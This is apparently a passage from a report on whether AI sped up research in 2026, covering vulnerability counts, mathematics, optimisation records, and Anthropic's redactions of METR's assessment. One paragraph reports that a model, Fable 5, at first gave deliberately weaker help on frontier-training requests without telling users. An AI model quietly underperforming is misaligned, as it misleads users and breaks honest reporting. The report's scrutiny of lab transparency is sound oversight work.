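| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Annual pace compared with 2025 | Number in 2026 marked as AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
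| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

AI was credited in many of the cURL and OpenSSL reports but in few of the others. For the others, people may have used AI without mentioning it, or spent more on ordinary searches because they feared what attackers could do with AI. Reports of more severe flaws generally accelerated less. The security company VulnCheck found that the number of flaws attackers are known to have used rose 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while reports of new flaws rose 45%. That gap may close, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its discovery.

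Mathematics probably sped up as well, but this is harder to measure. The number of combinatorics papers submitted to arXiv roughly doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. That shows how much people wrote, and perhaps how much AI wrote for them, without showing how much of it was worth knowing. Lists of famous open problems are a better guide to importance, though mathematicians solve these problems so rarely that the lists say little about speed. By August, people using AI had settled three listed questions in 2026:

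- the Jacobian conjecture, from Stephen Smale's list of eighteen problems
- Problem 44 on a list of 100 kept by the mathematician Ben Green
- half of Green's Problem 100

No one had solved any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that year. The Riemann hypothesis, proved three months later, is one of them and also appears on Smale's list and David Hilbert's 1900 list, so its proof changed three of METR's series at once.

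In contrast, none of METR's seven series on optimisation and algorithms showed a clear acceleration:

| Series | What people are trying to improve | Recent record | Known AI contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model to a set standard | Little progress from January to August 2025, steady progress afterwards | Five improvements, a fairly small share of the total |
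| CIFAR-10 | Time to train a network to label small images with 94% accuracy | Latest accepted record cut 2.59 seconds by about 23% | The latest record |
| Hutter Prize | Size of a compressed copy of part of Wikipedia | No change since October 2023 | None |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems | 13.1% faster in 2024, 0.6% in 2025 | None credited |
| MIPLIB | Best known answers to a library of similar problems | Most active in late 2019 and early 2020 | None stated |
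| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One small speed improvement |
| Matrix multiplication | Theoretical limit on the steps needed for very large matrices | Tiny improvement in 2024 | None |

METR found this puzzling. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems they attempted, using a simple model and very little computing power.

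The seven series are weaker evidence than they look, though. Gurobi releases one figure a year, and the latest was for 2025, so that series could not have shown any change in 2026. Records for text compression and matrix multiplication change so rarely that a few months without a new one mean very little. Only nanoGPT and CIFAR-10 involve training neural networks, and both include recent progress by AI. The nanoGPT record also started to improve steadily in September 2025, about when Anthropic's progress sped up. METR thinks it's conceivable that people were using AI on it without saying so.

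### Four explanations for the difference

METR offers four possible reasons why vulnerabilities and optimisation look so different, without choosing among them. They predict different things, so some fairly simple tests could help to tell them apart:

| Possible reason | A finding that would support it |
|---|---|
| People spend much more on AI to find vulnerabilities | Optimisation speeds up when someone spends as much on it |
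| AI is worse at optimisation, compared with people | The same model with the same budget succeeds in one field and fails in the other |
| Labs keep their discoveries secret | Internal records show much faster gains than public ones |
| The data are worse | More complete or better-dated records reveal a change that the old ones hid |

Spending certainly differs. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million worth of access to its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. There seems to have been no comparable donation for speeding up chess programs. But spending can't easily explain nanoGPT, where people had already used a lot of AI with little result. Jerry Tworek, quoted in METR's note, took this as a sign that "we have at least a few nights of good sleep ahead".

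Secrecy fits some of the pattern well. People who find a software flaw usually report it to the developer, and the fix then becomes public. A lab that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it secret, at least for a while, as Google did with AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula. The companies have also voluntarily announced gains from automated research. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored the training of a speculator, a component that helps a model produce text faster, and that the resulting improvements had raised efficiency by more than 15%. A gain like this would not appear in any of METR's seven series.

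But secrecy is unlikely to explain everything, because improvement in the chess program Stockfish did not speed up either, and AI companies have little commercial reason to hide improvements to it. Poor data can't be the reason, since a third party plays every development version 20,000 times against the same opponent. For chess, that leaves low spending or the difficulty of further improvement. Secrecy could still explain why public training methods did not improve faster, which is the part that matters for detecting a hidden loop.

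METR's later work at Anthropic makes difficulty a less convincing explanation in the case of AI research. If AI caused most of a doubling in the pace of progress there, it can be very useful for improving AI. The explanation could instead be that Anthropic spends far more on running its models than outsiders do, that it keeps the results private, or both. Outsiders can't easily separate the two, because Anthropic both pays for the search and decides whether to publish the results.

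The public versions of the models may also be less useful for this work. Anthropic's report on Fable 5 describes measures that limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about frontier model development, such as building systems for pretraining. At first the model gave weaker help without telling the user, and later it did so openly. Outsiders who relied on Fable could therefore have made fewer discoveries about training even if they published every one. To test this, someone would have to give the same optimisation problems to the restricted and unrestricted versions, which only Anthropic could arrange.

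### What Anthropic kept out of METR's assessment

Anthropic let METR choose its methods and reach its own conclusions, but removed most of METR's best evidence from the published assessment. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra points out that it also includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. An outsider would need estimates of algorithmic progress to find out whether progress inside a lab is faster than in the flat public series on optimisation.

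Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that the redactions made those conclusions harder for outsiders to verify, but defended the redactions because the removed details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it and thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

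The hidden evidence is not necessarily more dramatic than the public evidence. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were still very unsure what to make of it. Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could print, and he suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

Anthropic's August risk report is a rare case where the public and private versions can be compared directly. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator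 implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out most of the doubt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

Anthropic had relied on private evidence of this kind for some time. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that it depended substantially on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey, and that it gave only summaries of the results. Anthropic later estimated that Claude was leading less than 1% of the company's research at that time. Since Anthropic was withholding such data before most of the automation happened, the withholding alone can't show how much automation there is.

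An outsider can learn more from a redaction than from a missing paper. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, so readers know that something is missing, roughly what it concerns and what reason Anthropic gave. Nobody announces the papers that a lab decides not to write, so an observer who notices fewer papers has to guess whether any are missing, what they would have covered and why they weren't written.

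The arrangement also has weaknesses. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

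### The dispute over evaluators

Other evaluators were meanwhile negotiating over the same question. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company should not edit outside reviewers' main findings before publication, and OpenAI made a similar promise a few days later. But until at least 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what reviewers could publish, two people who knew about the talks told Reuters. Stan's summary of the Reuters report adds that the companies were especially worried that reviewers working inside a lab might take its secrets to a rival. They discussed having lab staff watch the reviewers and barring anyone from reviewing two labs at once.

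Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms until they knew its models better. METR's experience only partly matches this account, because METR chose its conclusions but not which evidence to publish. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that reviewers could disclose when it had made large cuts. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

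The dispute is good evidence that both companies consider details of their research valuable to competitors, but weak evidence of how much that research has sped up. A lab would want much the same contract if it had useful trade secrets and no automation, or if it expected an embarrassing review.

### One company, observed for a few months

Anthropic's case shows that a lab can accelerate a great deal without releasing less research or code, but it is weaker evidence about how often that happens. Suppose one person thinks 70% of accelerating labs would release noticeably less, and another thinks only 30% would. A lab that accelerates without releasing noticeably less is about 2.3 times as probable on the second view (0.7 ÷ 0.3), so someone who thought the two views equally likely should now give the second a 70% chance. This calculation treats Anthropic as a fair test, although it was already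 publishing very little capabilities research and so had little to cut.

Anthropic also had unusual reasons to be open. It was selling shares to the public that autumn, and investors would want to know about anything transforming its business. Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration supported his argument. A company without these motives might have admitted no evaluators and published no figures, so its acceleration would be missing from the 2026 record. The proposed signal is meant to detect such companies, and Anthropic's behaviour can't show how they would act.

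The period is also short. METR compared about a year of faster progress with the nineteen months before it, and most of the public evidence appeared between June and November 2026. If Anthropic decided in the summer not to write some papers, the drop might not be visible until 2027. A similar assessment at Google DeepMind would be a better test, because DeepMind publishes enough papers for a drop to be noticeable.
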